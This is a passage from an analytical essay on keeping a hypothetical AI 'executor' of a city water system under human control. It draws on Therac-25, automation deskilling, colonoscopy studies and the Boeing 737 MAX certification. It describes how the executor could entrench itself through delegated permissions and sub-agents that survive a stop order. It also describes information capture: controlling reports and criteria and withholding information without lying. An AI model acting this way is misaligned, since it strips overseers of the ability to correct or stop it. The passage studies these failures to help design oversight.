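Engineers sometimes hand a safeguard to software in the same way. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and government records to reconstruct what happened when the manufacturer of a radiation therapy machine did this.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had helped build two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both could work without their computers and had the usual hardware interlocks, which physically stop the beam unless the machine is set up correctly. AECL designed the Therac-25 around computer control and chose to replace many of these interlocks with software. The commercial version came out in late 1982, and hospitals installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Three of those patients died from the overdose or related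 complications.

The two accidents in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986 are the best understood. The machine could treat patients with X-rays or electrons, and X-rays needed a beam current about 100 times as strong. An operator typed "x" by mistake, changed it to "e" and finished editing within about eight seconds, while the software was still setting the magnets. Only part of the software applied the correction, so the machine fired a far too powerful beam without the equipment in place to spread it.

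The Therac-20 had the same programming error. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. After he heard about Tyler, he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. Leveson and Turner explain that independent circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accidents usually provide, since the same error injured nobody on the machine that kept its independent circuits.

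Monitoring failed at the same time. In the March accident, the beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured it, so the display showed only 6 units of radiation delivered out of 202 requested. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 prescribed. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor did not work, so the operator saw only an apparent underdose and pressed the key to continue. Elsewhere, staff threw away the trays that might have explained a patient's striped burn before they realised the burn was abnormal.

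The case is weaker evidence about the other four accidents. The one in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 came from a different software fault. The software checked the position of a turntable only when a counter was not zero, and the counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, so the software skipped the check. Nobody can now establish which software errors caused the first three accidents. Leveson and Turner also warn against blaming any single cause. Besides the removal of the interlocks, they list poor software engineering, unrealistic risk assessments and AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries.

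No regulator examined and approved the removal of the interlocks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a notification before sale, showing that the product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors, although the machine relied on software for much of its safety. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10<sup>−11</sup>, without justification. The case shows that removing an independent safeguard can look harmless for years, and that software can have a good safety record while another device contains its faults without anyone noticing. Given how limited these reviews were, it doesn't show that careful reviewers would have missed the problem.

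A later change to the machine is closer to step 4. After the July 1985 accident in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL told users to check the turntable by eye before treatment. It could not reproduce the failure but suspected a faulty switch, and it modified the switches and the software. After the FDA audited the modifications, users heard that they could return to normal procedures, which ended the independent visual check. AECL claimed that the new arrangement was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima developed a strange burn that December, the hospital's experienced staff did not believe that the machine had overdosed her, and their physicist later gave those modifications as the reason.

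### Telling a replacement from a reduction

A water utility has to change its monitoring over time because sensors drift and suppliers stop making parts. The board can allow for this by protecting functions instead of specific equipment, and it can use the five properties to help define what each function includes. A change is a replacement if it keeps all of those functions, and otherwise it is a reduction.

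Suppose step 4 avoids every fault described so far except the loss of independence. The board could compare its options like this:

| | Laboratory's old gauges | Laboratory's new gauges | Executor's dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 12 sites | 12 sites | 40 sites |
| Fidelity | Within 0.1 mg/l | Within 0.05 mg/l | Within 0.05 mg/l |
| Delay | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Retention | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
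| Who can alter the reading | Laboratory | Laboratory | Executor |

The new gauges are a replacement because they are at least as good as the old ones on every row. The dashboard is better on four rows, but it is still a reduction if the laboratory's gauges are removed, because a more precise figure doesn't help the board find out whether the executor has altered it. The city can have both benefits by adding the dashboard and keeping the gauges, but it would then have to maintain two systems.

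Some changes make one property worse without costing the board anything it needs. A more precise gauge might take 75 minutes to report instead of 15. At the treatment works, where the board has four hours to learn of a bad dose, that is an acceptable replacement. At a pumping station only two and a half hours from the nearest homes, where closing the valves still takes two hours, the board has just 30 minutes, and the same gauge would be a reduction. The board therefore has to compare channels against the decisions that depend on them. (Taking a sensor out for an afternoon's calibration is a temporary loss, which calls for rules of its own.)

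Running the old and new channels side by side is a good test of fidelity and delay, provided the test includes periods when something is wrong. The laboratory could send water with too little chlorine through a test line without telling the executor, and see what each channel reports. But matching readings are little evidence that the channels are independent, as with the two chlorine monitors that agreed for a year. To check independence, somebody has to find out who can change the software, who calibrates the sensors and what would make both channels fail together.

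Borger's blown fuses suggest another test, counting how often the old safeguard acts before anyone removes it. If the manual crews have corrected the executor's valve settings eleven times this year, they are not redundant. A count of zero is weaker evidence the other way, since the crews may be there for an event that happens once in twenty years. A Vancouver clinic had added an interlock to its own Therac-25. At a users' meeting, AECL called the interlock redundant, and the users disagreed. In its final corrections of 1987, AECL added an independent hardware shutdown and a separate sensor for the turntable's position, which several groups had asked for since the Hamilton accident.

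The FDA also insisted that AECL repeat rigorous testing after every software modification. Leveson and Turner add that designers should record the reasons for their decisions, so that a later change doesn't undo one by accident. The water board could put a note beside each gauge naming the later steps that rely on it. Anyone proposing to retire the laboratory's chlorine gauge would then see that step 8 depends on it.

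A safeguard can also lose its independence while remaining in place. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. If the city fits its hand-operated valves with electronic locks that the executor's software opens, the crews will need the executor's cooperation to shut off the water.

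## Steps that make the executor hard to overrule or replace

With electronic locks on the hand-operated valves, the water board would have the same readings as before and understand them just as well, but it would need a software engineer as well as a crew to shut a valve against the executor's instructions. A step like this causes entrenchment, which means the executor becomes harder or more expensive to overrule, replace or do without. The board may then see a harm, judge it correctly and still have good reason to put up with it.

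### What it costs to say no

A sensible board overrules the executor only when the harm it would avoid is greater than the cost of overruling. If overruling costs $200,000, the board stops any harm greater than that. If a step raises the cost to $2 million, the board will also tolerate harms between $200,000 and $2 million, even though it sees them as clearly as before.

Each fault therefore costs the city either *h* or *c*, whichever is smaller, because the board either bears the harm or pays to prevent it. Suppose five faults come up over the life of the plan:

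| Harm if the board does nothing | Loss when overruling costs 2 | Loss when overruling costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (tolerates) | 1 (tolerates) |
| 5 | 2 (overrules) | 5 (tolerates) |
| 10 | 2 (overrules) | 10 (tolerates) |
| 15 | 2 (overrules) | 15 (tolerates) |
| 30 | 2 (overrules) | 20 (overrules) |
| Total | 9 | 51 |

The city loses 42 more units, 24 of them from the three faults that the board now tolerates. The other 18 come from the worst fault, which the board still stops, though doing so now loses the city ten times as much.

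The table applies when the board is certain about each harm. If the board thinks a harm is real only with probability *p*, it should overrule when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*. For a harm of 30, it needs to be about 7% sure if the loss from overruling (*c*) is 2 units, and 67% sure if the loss is 20. In the second case it will wait for more evidence, and people may be drinking the water in the meantime.

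Stepwise approval can make this worse when a harm repeats. Suppose a fault does 5 units of damage every month, and overruling the executor would end it at a one-time loss of 20 units. Over a year the fault does 60 units of damage, so the board should overrule the executor. But if the board meets monthly and compares only that month's damage with the loss from overruling, it will tolerate the fault at all twelve meetings.

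### How the cost rises

Step 5, which retires the manual crews, removes an alternative to the executor. Before it, the board could have the crews run the pumps on overtime, at a cost of 2. Afterwards, it would have to find contractors, equip them and teach them the network, which might cost 20. The board can still order the executor to stop, but a city can't go without water while the board looks for a replacement.

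In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) distinguishes systems that can shut themselves down when something goes wrong, because shutting down is simple and cheap, from those that must be stabilised instead, such as aircraft in flight and some industrial processes. A water network also has to keep running, since hospitals and fire hydrants need pressure all day. A stop button is therefore of little use to the board unless someone else can run the pumps.

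The executor may also become the only one who knows how to run the network. The crews know which valves stick and which streets flood, but they probably never wrote much of this down. Two years after step 5, the executor may also have rearranged the network around its own timetable, in which case even the old crews would return to a system that nobody has ever run by hand. A manual would be of limited help. Bainbridge argues that people who learn about a process in a classroom, without practice, won't understand or remember much of it. She also describes operators who come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing, which someone called in during an emergency has no time to do.

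Then other systems start to rely on the executor. Step 7 connects billing to new meters, and the executor may end up collecting the readings. The fire service might use the executor's pressure forecasts, and the roads department might schedule digging around its repair plan. If reconnecting each of six systems elsewhere adds 3 units to *c*, then *c* rises from 2 to 20, even with every crew member still on the payroll. The board may never vote on any of this, because each department decides for itself whether to connect. The department gets the benefit without bearing the added difficulty of overruling the executor.

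Delegated permissions also make the executor harder to overrule. To save time, staff let the executor order chemicals, book contractors and unlock pumping stations. A board that wants to overrule it must then find and withdraw each permission. The executor will have used some of them to make commitments that still bind the city, such as a three-year chemical contract. If the executor holds the only administrator account for the valve controllers, cutting off its access would lock everyone else out.

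Finally, the executor may pass its authority to other AI agents. Suppose it creates three sub-agents to manage pressure, repairs and chemicals, and each of those creates three more. Twelve sub-agents now hold permissions that started with the executor, and stopping the executor need not stop them. If the board has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has only a 54% chance of finding all twelve. The order to stop may also fail to get through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists, among the weaknesses of systems with several agents, that one agent may not give another the information it needs. Engineers can avoid much of this by making every sub-agent's permissions expire with those of the agent that created it, but they have to build that in before the sub-agents start work. (Rules on successor agents can require it.)

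### Dependence that the city can end

The city already depends on an electricity company and a chlorine supplier, which is more sensible than making its own electricity and chlorine. Depending on the executor can be just as reasonable. The board has to ask whether the benefit outweighs the added losses, including the greater difficulty of overruling the executor, and whether it could end the arrangement in practice.

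The five faults give a way to compare options. Suppose keeping the full crews over the life of the plan costs 45 units in wages, while a skeleton crew costs 10 and lets the board overrule the executor for 6.

| | Wages | Cost of overruling once | Loss from the five faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full crews | 45 | 2 | 9 | 54 |
| Skeleton crew | 10 | 6 | 24 | 34 |
| No crews | 0 | 20 | 51 | 51 |

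On these figures, step 5 is better than keeping the full crews, so a board that could only vote yes or no should vote yes. The skeleton crew is better still, but the board won't find that out unless somebody proposes it. The ranking also depends on the number of faults, which nobody knows in advance. With twice as many faults of each kind, having no crews becomes the worst option, at 102 units, compared with 63 for the full crews and 58 for the skeleton crew.

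The board's ability to end the arrangement depends partly on practical readiness. A contract may let the city leave with 90 days' notice, but that doesn't help if hiring and training new crews takes a year. Dependence becomes a serious problem when *c* keeps rising and nobody is measuring it, so the board could have the skeleton crew run one district by hand for a weekend and record what went wrong and what it cost. It could also set a ceiling on *c* and refuse new connections to the executor that would push *c* above it, unless the department concerned keeps its own fallback.

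### Whether people in reserve keep their skills

The skeleton crew costs the same every year, but it may become less useful. Bainbridge's paper is the standard account of why. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. But physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how far and how fast to turn a control. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, but after a long spell of watching may overshoot and correct as a novice would, so that the process swings back and forth. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

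Bainbridge cites experiments showing that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to enforce attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also reports concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The best systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so they may need the most spending on training. This is a problem for step 5, where the saving on wages depends on a reliable executor needing fewer skilled people around it.

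Bainbridge drew on older studies of process control and aviation and reported no new experiment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also reports no new experiment, but extends her argument to AI agents, with some examples from software development. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Users who face repeated approval requests stop paying attention to what they approve. This decline affects the board more than the crews because it weakens the ability to judge a step, while the crews' lost practice makes the board's decisions harder to enforce.

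One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while a long plan is under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The accompanying evidence is largely self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, which is quite different from reviewing a plan.

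### Unaided colonoscopy after exposure to AI

More direct measurements come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

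*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the tool. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

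| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The last row matters for anyone deciding whether to retire a fallback. In the two groups examined after the tool arrived, AI appears to raise detection by 2.9 points. But a few months earlier, the doctors' detection rate without AI had been 3.1 points higher than their later rate with it, although the adjusted analysis indicates that this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work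 had already got worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, finds this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. The water board could still make this mistake. Step 3 gives one district's pumps to the executor. If the crews get worse through lack of practice, a later comparison will favour the executor, and the board may retire the crews partly because of a decline the plan caused.

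The Polish result is a weak basis for a general rule, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to AI exposure and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled between the study's two periods. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate. But those patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, and the age adjustment only separated those under 60 from the rest. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest, as one would expect if those starting rates had been partly luck. The study also has no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether every later patient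 examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. If the doctors did get worse, they may mostly have missed smaller growths.

Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the tool and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

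This is not a straightforward replication. Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided work after the tool was gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A temporary effect could therefore appear in Poland and not in Norway. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline in finding very small growths. Finally, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors, who had an average of nearly a year and a half between the first and last phases.

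A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in timing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed results for three years at one centre after AI was installed in half the examination rooms. In 4,712 matched patients, the detection rate without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates kept improving. The tool remained in use, so a temporary effect can't explain the difference from Poland here. But three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out.

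The same data raise a separate doubt about judging by a single rate. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to the Japanese study, reports that doctors without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as doctors using it. The letter suggests that the tool may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones, though this is only a possibility because the patients were not randomly assigned. A better overall rate would be a poor reason to retire a fallback if the executor were better at common problems but worse at rare, serious ones.

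Together, the colonoscopy studies show that a decline within months is possible, but not that it is usual. They also provide little evidence about complete disuse, because every doctor in them went on performing colonoscopies. The retired crews would do no work on the network, and a skeleton crew might do very little. For such cases, Bainbridge suggests giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or time on a simulator where that isn't practical. She warns that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. For the water board, regular manual work in one district would keep the crew in practice and show whether overruling the executor still costs 6.

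### Whether replaceable parts make a replaceable whole

Drexler's open agency model gives a reason to expect less entrenchment. He argues that an agent with its own goals may defend them against change, whereas people can give a generative planner a different prompt. He adds that executors have limited schedules and budgets, while open-ended goals may lead an agent to plan secretly for more power. Because people keep developing and directing many different systems, they don't need to have set one dominant agent's goals correctly at the start. If the pump controller performs badly, the city buys another, and the controller has no reason to object.

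Critics have replied that a system made of many parts can still be very hard to change. The goals of corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies, for example, can be notoriously hard to correct from outside. An organisation can also drift in a direction that none of its well-meaning members wanted. Time and budget limits constrain a single agent too, so any protection they give doesn't depend on having many parts.

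Neither corporations nor ant colonies show that a set of AI services would defend itself. People in a company often resist change to protect their jobs, and an AI component might have no such interest. Ant colonies don't depend on that kind of interest, but they evolved to survive. However, people would still have reasons to keep the executor. The firm that sells it wants to keep the contract, and the manager at the utility who recommended it would rather not explain why it has to be replaced.

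More importantly, the executor can become entrenched in the ways described above without defending itself. The fire service connects to the pressure forecasts because they are useful, and each such connection makes the executor harder to remove, whether or not it has goals. Drexler's argument is about whether a component would resist replacement, but the board also needs to know how hard it would be for the city to replace the executor.

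A single part may be easy to replace even when the whole arrangement is not. Suppose ten components run the network, and the city can swap any one of them for 1 unit as long as the new one works with the other nine. The city can then fix a fault inside the pump controller for 1 unit. But suppose the fault lies in the way all ten share data, so that a wrong pressure reading spreads through the whole system. A new controller would have to use the same data in the same way, so it would have the same problem. The board might need to replace all ten components at once, with no working system to fall back on in the meantime.

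Separate components help most when one can take over from another. If two executors each run half the network and either could run all of it, the board can dismiss one and keep the water flowing. This protection weakens if both use the same underlying model, or if neither has ever run the other half. The city will also have a reason to merge them, because pump timing, leaks and water pressure affect one another, and a single system that handles all of them may do better than several that each handle one. Drexler expects merging planning, action and auditing into one opaque process to have serious drawbacks and only illusory gains in simplicity. That seems right for auditing, where a merger would remove the independent check. It is less obvious for the executors, since merging them could save money that the city would see in its first annual budget.

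## Steps that put the reviewers' information in the executor's hands

Step 6 of the water plan makes the executor's weekly report the only thing the board reads, though it changes nothing in the water system itself. Board members used to see laboratory results and customers' complaints for themselves. Step 6 therefore creates information capture, which means that the party under review controls the evidence or the criteria that reviewers judge by.

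A report can mislead the board even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose complaints about cloudy water double in one old district and fall everywhere else. The executor correctly reports that complaints across the city fell by 10%. If the board could read the complaints, somebody might notice that many came from the same few streets and ask about cracked pipes there before approving step 9, which lowers the water pressure at night.

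The same thing can happen to the board's other sources of judgement. Its AI evaluator reads whatever documents people give it, so after step 6 it also depends on the weekly report. Before step 8, the board might ask for a trial of the dosing software, and the executor might schedule it for two mild weeks with steady demand, simply because that is convenient. (AI agents that write the tests for their own work raise a similar problem.) The city's only water chemist might also retire, and the board might start asking the firm that sells the executor instead.

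Changes to the criteria are probably the hardest to notice. Suppose the board scores safety by counting the hours in which any district has low pressure. Planned repairs keep worsening the score, so the executor proposes counting only the hours when low pressure is unplanned, and the board agrees. But step 9 lowers the pressure every night on purpose, so none of those hours will count.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

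*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's directors but often little control over them.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability *u*, and the subordinate does so with probability *v*. A boss who knows picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because picking for herself could land her with something much worse. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

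*u* × *B* + (1 − *u*) × *v* × *a* × *B*,

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project and *a* is the share of that value she can expect from his. The subordinate has real authority in a fraction (1 − *u*) × *v* of cases.

Here the water board takes the boss's place, with *v* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.6. If the board is informed 80% of the time, the executor's preference settles 18% of decisions, and the board gets 91% of the best possible value. If step 6 cuts *u* to 20%, the executor's preference settles 72% of decisions and the board gets 63%, even though its vote has the same legal force as before.

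A board can accept a proposal it knows little about without being lazy. In Aghion and Tirole's model, accepting is the best an uninformed boss can do, as long as the subordinate's proposals benefit her on average. Lack of time has the same effect as lack of access to information. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when it arrives.

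In the model, the subordinate also has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose he knows something that would make the projects easier for the boss to investigate. If she finds out what they are worth, she will choose her favourite, which gives him perhaps 40% of the benefit he would get from his own. If she doesn't, he has a 90% chance of knowing enough to get his favourite chosen. So he does better by keeping the information to himself, which he can do without lying.

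Aghion and Tirole argue that a boss may gain from knowing less, even though she loses some control, because a subordinate who expects her to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. This could apply to the firm that sells the executor, which might invest less in improvements that the board is likely to refuse. It applies less obviously to an AI planner, because a generative model that answers a prompt may search just as hard whether or not the board is well informed. In that case, the city would give up control and get nothing in return.

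### What a worse signal costs

Sometimes a step leaves the board with a noisier version of the same information. In statistics, one signal is a garbling of another if you could produce it from the other by adding randomness, without looking at the facts again. Suppose the laboratory labels each proposed step good or bad and is right 95% of the time. If a clerk tosses a coin for each label and reverses the label on heads, the board receives labels that are right half the time.

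Garbling a signal can never help a board that understands the signal. If the board has a rule for using the clerk's labels, it could get the same results from the laboratory's labels by tossing the coin itself and then applying that rule. So the board can do at least as well with the laboratory's labels as with the clerk's, whatever it is deciding and however bad each possible mistake would be.

The converse is harder to prove. If every decision-maker who reasons correctly about probabilities does at least as well with one signal as with another, then the second is a garbling of the first. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains this equivalence. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended an earlier result of this kind to signals with infinitely many possible values.

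The argument assumes that the board knows how noisy its signal is. To see what happens when it doesn't, suppose that a later step is bad with probability 0.2. Approving a good step is worth 1, approving a bad one costs 10, and rejecting a step is worth 0. With a 95% accurate signal, the board approves whenever the label is good. Per decision, it gains

0.8 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.76 from good steps

and loses

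0.2 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.10 from bad ones,

which leaves 0.66. The table repeats the calculation for weaker signals.

| Accuracy of the signal | Board that knows the accuracy | Board that still believes it is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0 (rejects everything) | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0 (rejects everything) | −0.60 |

Following the signal loses money when its accuracy is below about 71%, so a board that knows the accuracy is that low will reject everything and lose the 0.66 that the good signal was worth. If the accuracy falls to 50% and nobody tells the board, it will keep following the signal and lose 1.26 compared with before, almost twice as much.

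Hidden degradation is also worse in practice than open degradation, because nobody has a reason to look for it while the board goes on approving projects. If the board rejected everything, it would soon hear from people whose good projects it had turned down, and somebody would want to repair the signal.

The board can't always detect random labels from a change in its approval rate. It approves 77% of steps with the 95% signal and only 50% with the coin-toss labels, which is a visible drop. But if the new report marks 23% of steps as bad at random, the board still approves 77% of steps and loses 0.92 per decision.

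In this example a board that knows its signal is useless rejects everything, while the uninformed boss in the earlier model accepts everything, because the average proposal is worth approving in that model but not in this one. If only 5% of steps were bad, approving all of them would be worth 0.45 per decision, so a board without useful information should do so. Once more than one step in 11 is bad, it should reject them all. This is a problem for the water board because the first steps of the plan are harmless repairs and surveys. If the board estimates the share of bad steps from experience, its estimate will be lowest just before steps 8 to 10.

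The executor may know things that the laboratory never measured, so a new report is not always a garbling of the old sources. Suppose the laboratory catches every bad step but condemns 40% of the good ones, while the executor's report never condemns a good step but misses 30% of the bad ones. Nobody could produce either signal by adding noise to the other, so which is better depends on the stakes. When a bad step causes a loss of 10, the laboratory's signal is worth 0.48 and the executor's report 0.20. If the loss were only 1, the report would be worth 0.74, and a board with only the laboratory's signal would do best to ignore it and approve everything, for 0.60. So the planner could be right that the report is better for everyday decisions, and the board could still regret relying on it at step 8.

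### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In each crash it did so repeatedly because a single faulty sensor gave wrong readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the 737 MAX in March 2017.

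The FAA kept the right to refuse certification, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, judged on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its rules. Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* describes government charts in which Boeing's share of the certification plans grew from one-third to nearly 90% in three years. Investigators found cases where the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to Aviacionaldia's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021). In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure".

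That survey appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The report describes several things that Boeing knew and apparently did not pass on:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
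- In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes warned that calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not take them to the FAA.

The 2013 minutes fit the model of the quiet subordinate well. Boeing expected closer scrutiny to be expensive, and it could avoid some of that scrutiny by choosing how to describe the system.

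In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabilizer at low speed. A few hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Their approval also kept MCAS from the pilots, who were the people most likely to notice it misbehaving in service.

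Boeing did not submit certification documents on the stronger version of MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), which cites a government inspector's timeline of the certification. FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes, but Courthouse News, citing the same timeline, reports that the engineers responsible for certification did not.

The FAA's beliefs about MCAS also affected what it examined. Its officials concentrated on areas they considered riskier, such as the larger engines and the landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals for certifying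 it. The FAA therefore needed information from Boeing to decide how closely to check the company's work.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review panel, describes how MCAS grew from a "relatively benign" system into a much more aggressive one. This is close to hidden degradation, because an FAA official who remembered the early version would have had a roughly correct picture until Boeing changed the software. An official who knew he had no current description could have asked for one. The panel also found that the FAA had followed its rule for approving changes to existing aircraft, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

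The inquiries agree that the FAA did not properly understand MCAS, but they explain this differently. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames concealment by Boeing and a regulator too close to the company, while conceding that the representatives broke no rules in some of the cases where they stayed silent. It could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and put more weight on gaps in guidance and communication. Nobody can show that a well-informed FAA would have refused the design. But the case is good evidence that a reviewer with full power to reject a dangerous change can approve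 it because most of the reviewer's information comes from the applicant.

After the crashes, the FAA appointed a board of independent experts to evaluate the redesigned software. The *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) presents their work. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues. Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification in December 2020. The Department of Transportation OIG made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. In June 2026, two were still open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft.

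Retesting the aircraft did not fully solve the problem of who controlled the evidence. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the simulator tests the FAA was running to recertify the aircraft, which measured how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

### Whether several AI advisers restore independence

A city could reply that it doesn't have to depend on one report, because it can get advice from several AI systems. Drexler's open agency model relies on something similar, with separate systems criticising and comparing plans. How much this helps depends on what the advisers have in common.

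If the advisers all read only the executor's weekly report, their combined advice can't contain more information than the report does. They may still be useful, because the board is busy and an adviser may spot figures that don't add up. But if the report gives only a citywide total of complaints about cloudy water, no number of advisers can discover from it that the complaints come from one old district.

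Suppose the report and the laboratory's results each leave out the problem in 20% of bad steps, independently of each other. Suppose also that each AI model recognises 90% of the problems that appear in the material it is given, and that the board investigates a step if any adviser raises a problem.

| Advisers | Share of bad steps that at least one catches |
|---|---|
| One model reading the executor's report | 72% |
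| Three copies of that model reading the report | 72% |
| Three unrelated models reading the report | 80% |
| Two copies of one model, one reading the report and the other the laboratory's results | 86% |
| Two unrelated models, one reading each source | 92% |

With these made-up figures, adding a second source helps more than adding two models. In the table, copies share all their blind spots and unrelated models share none. Real advisers probably fall somewhere in between. The table also omits false alarms, which become more frequent as the board adds advisers.

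Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. If they all learned from engineering manuals that understate how fast chlorine breaks down in old iron pipes, they could all endorse the same inadequate dose. Similarly, if several developers reward models for answers that people rate highly, and the raters prefer confident, tidy reports, the models may all accept such reports from the executor too readily.

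These are reasons to expect shared errors, but they don't establish how common such errors are. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists correlated failure and cost as drawbacks of organising several agents into a team. It also cites work in which debates between agents drifted from the original problem, and comparisons suggesting that some of the reported benefits of teams may come simply from using more computing power.

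A board can look for shared errors in its own advisers by giving them old plans whose faults it already knows. Suppose two advisers each miss 100 faults out of 1,000. If their errors were independent, they would have about 10 misses in common. If they have 60 in common, the second adviser catches only 40 of the 100 faults the first one missed, even though each catches 90% of the faults when tested alone. The result depends on which faults are in the test, so the executor should not choose them.

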